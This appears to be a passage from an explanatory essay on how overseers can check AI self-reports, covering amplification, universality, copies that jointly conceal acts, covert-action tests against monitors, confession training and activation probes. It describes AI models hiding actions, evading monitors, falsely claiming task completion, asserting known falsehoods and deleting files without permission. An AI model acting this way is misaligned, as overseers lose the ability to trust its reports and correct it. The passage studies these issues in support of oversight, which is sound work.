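A more hopeful line of work treats copies as assistants rather than witnesses. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person faces a question that is too hard for them and for the model. They split it into easier questions, send each to a copy of the model, and combine the answers. The person and the copies together are slower than a single run but can answer more. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round:

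new model ≈ what the person could answer with copies of the old model.

The experiments used puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model received a table showing where each number leads and had to work out where a traveller would end up after many steps. To find the position after 16 steps, the program queried the model for the position after eight steps, then for the position eight steps beyond that. The model learned to answer such questions directly, without an outside source of correct answers to the hard ones.

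For the office assistant, the hard question is how often it asks before deleting files. The manager could have 100 copies each clear a test folder, have other copies sort the transcripts, and add up the results. The manager could then train the model to answer "about seven times in ten" in a single run, without fresh samples. But attempts to train models on their own samples have so far had narrow success, and the training can change the behaviour the model is reporting.

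Christiano's larger hope, which he set out in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), is that the person and their copies would end up knowing everything the model knows. He calls this universality. Roughly, let a be their estimate of some quantity X, and let b be whatever the model believes about X. They know at least as much as the model if

E[X | a, b] ≈ a,

which means that learning the model's belief wouldn't change their estimate. Suppose they put the chance of an unauthorised deletion at 30 percent, but the model has information implying that hurried users make it 60 percent. Finding this out would move their estimate, so they have missed something that the model could act on. Christiano requires the condition to hold for any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the model, which avoids having to choose among the accounts of belief that divide philosophers.

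Universality is a target, and Christiano did not prove that any practical system reaches it. One obstacle is that some knowledge may not split into questions that copies can answer separately. Errors also add up. If an answer depends on 100 smaller ones and each is right 99 percent of the time, all 100 are right only 37 percent of the time. A majority vote among three copies on each smaller question raises this to 97 percent if the copies' mistakes are independent.

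A vote among copies can't correct a blind spot they all share. If every copy has learned to treat "temp" folders as worthless, the copies that sort the transcripts may class a deletion there as tidying up rather than as an unauthorized deletion. The manager then reads that the assistant asked first in every case that mattered. If developers train the next model on that result, the model will state the same false claim in a single run, with no transcripts for anyone to check.

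### When copies have the same reason to hide something

The discussion so far has assumed that the copies are trying to answer truthfully. Copies that want to conceal something can tell the same lie without coordinating. They have the same weights, so if one has a reason to deny an act to an interviewer, the others in the same position have it too. If 300 copies all deny deleting files without asking, the model may never do it, or it may do it and hide it. Their agreement is no better evidence of candour than it was of an inner state when training could have taught them the answer.

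Large samples can still expose imperfect concealment. If each concealing copy has a 1 percent chance of admitting the truth, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 copies will. A frequency report would show the admission as one answer in 300, but a report of only the majority answer would omit it. The admission might also be false, so the overseer would have to check it against the files.

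*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether models favour their own kind. Cassel and colleagues put five models in seven settings where they could help or harm other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, but they measured apparent concern and did not test whether one copy would lie to protect another.

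Tests of covert action measure how well current models can hide things when told to. In SHADE-Arena, an agent must complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic found that Opus 5 succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. In another test, set in realistic software environments, the figure was below 1 percent. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert tasks undetected and at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found no long-term strategic deception, which is reassuring to the extent that the monitor would have recognised it.

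An overseer can test the copies' candour by asking them about events the overseer already knows about. The manager could keep logs of test runs in which the assistant deleted files without permission, show copies the transcripts, and ask what happened. If the copies deny deletions that the logs record, their agreement about anything the logs don't cover is weak evidence. Giving the transcripts to a model from a different family also helps, because that model can read them as well as a copy can and is less likely to share a reason to hide something.

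### Evidence about the run that acted

Often the question is about one run. For example, the manager finds a file missing and wants to know whether the assistant deleted it. Interviewing copies would at best show how likely the assistant was to delete it. The run that cleaned the folder has its own transcript in its context, so it can at least describe what it did.

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such descriptions honest in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After a model finishes its answer, they ask it for a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and notes where it was unsure. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it. The researchers trained a version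 of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to bring out bad behaviour. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases.

That figure is the share of all answers in which the model misbehaved and did not confess, so its meaning depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke the rules in 44 percent of answers, it confessed to nine violations in ten, but if it broke them in 8.8 percent, it confessed to only half. An overseer would want to know what share of violations the model confessed to, for each kind of violation.

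Joglekar and colleagues thought most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deceit. A model can confess only to what it recognises as a violation. For example, an assistant that takes "clear it out" as permission to delete files will sincerely report that it followed instructions. A confession also comes after the action, so the files may already be gone.

Later models give better accounts of their work without a separate confession. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported, and that its written reasoning was a good reflection of what it did next. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than previous models did. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent models to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged that the falsehood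 would do little harm. An office assistant told to reassure customers may give them a different account from the one it would give a tester.

#### Reading internal activity

An overseer with access to a model's activations has evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic tried to use such evidence in its welfare assessment of Mythos Preview. It asked the model 450 questions about the model's circumstances and used probes to measure activity associated with emotions, while a separate judge scored the emotion expressed in the text. The correlations between the probe measurements and the judge's scores ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was. Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

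Some mismatches looked like hidden distress, but Anthropic doesn't conclude that the model was hiding anything. When the model described something that worked like resistance but was "not distress exactly", the judge gave a low score for negative emotion, while activity linked to depression was well above average. In other answers, patterns researchers had labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" became active as the model wrote about not wanting to perform contentment. The probes respond to the idea of an emotion in any character, including the user or someone in a story, so a sentence about faking a smile can activate them because of its subject.

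Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a full account of how a model works has proved hard to reach, and that his team at Anthropic now puts more weight on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone well, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

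Such descriptions are most useful when they connect a state to something the run did. In the audit of Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses, a transcript counted as showing awareness of a test only if the judge could tie that awareness to a particular choice. By that standard, the share of transcripts showing awareness rose from 32 percent for Opus 5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. The link is still the judge's interpretation. To show that the state caused the choice, researchers would have to suppress the state and see whether the model chose differently.

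The best evidence about the missing file is the system's command log, which shows whether the run deleted it. The run's own account and a reading of its activations may help explain why, and the manager can check both against the log.

### What a usable report states

An overseer can use a self-sampling report only if they can tell what it is a sample of. For the office assistant, a sufficient one might contain the following:

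| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | A fresh conversation each time, with the user's exact request, a copy of the real folder and the tools the product uses |
| Settings | The model version, temperature 1, reasoning switched on, one agent per task |
| Number of runs | 300, none of which could see another's work |
| Frequencies | 207 asked before deleting (69 percent, 95 percent interval 64 to 74), 91 deleted without asking, and 2 stopped with an error |
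| Reader | A program that sorted the runs by their file commands, with a person checking 30 of them |
| Bound on unseen behaviour | No run touched a file outside the folder, so in this context the rate is probably below 1 percent |

The easiest detail to leave out of the report is who or what classified the transcripts. A program that looks for delete commands will miss a run that overwrites a file with an empty one, and a copy of the assistant may excuse what the assistant did. Keeping the transcripts lets someone else recount the runs with different categories. The report also needs to state the conditions under which the bound was measured, because 300 clean runs on one folder do not establish the same bound for a folder with other files and a more impatient user.

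A report that followed the same list for Opus 5's estimate of its own moral patienthood would separate the automated interviews from the three in which the model had read background documents. It would also give each copy's estimate, because anyone deciding how to treat the model would want to know whether an average of 41 percent came from every copy estimating 41 or from an even split between 5 and 77.
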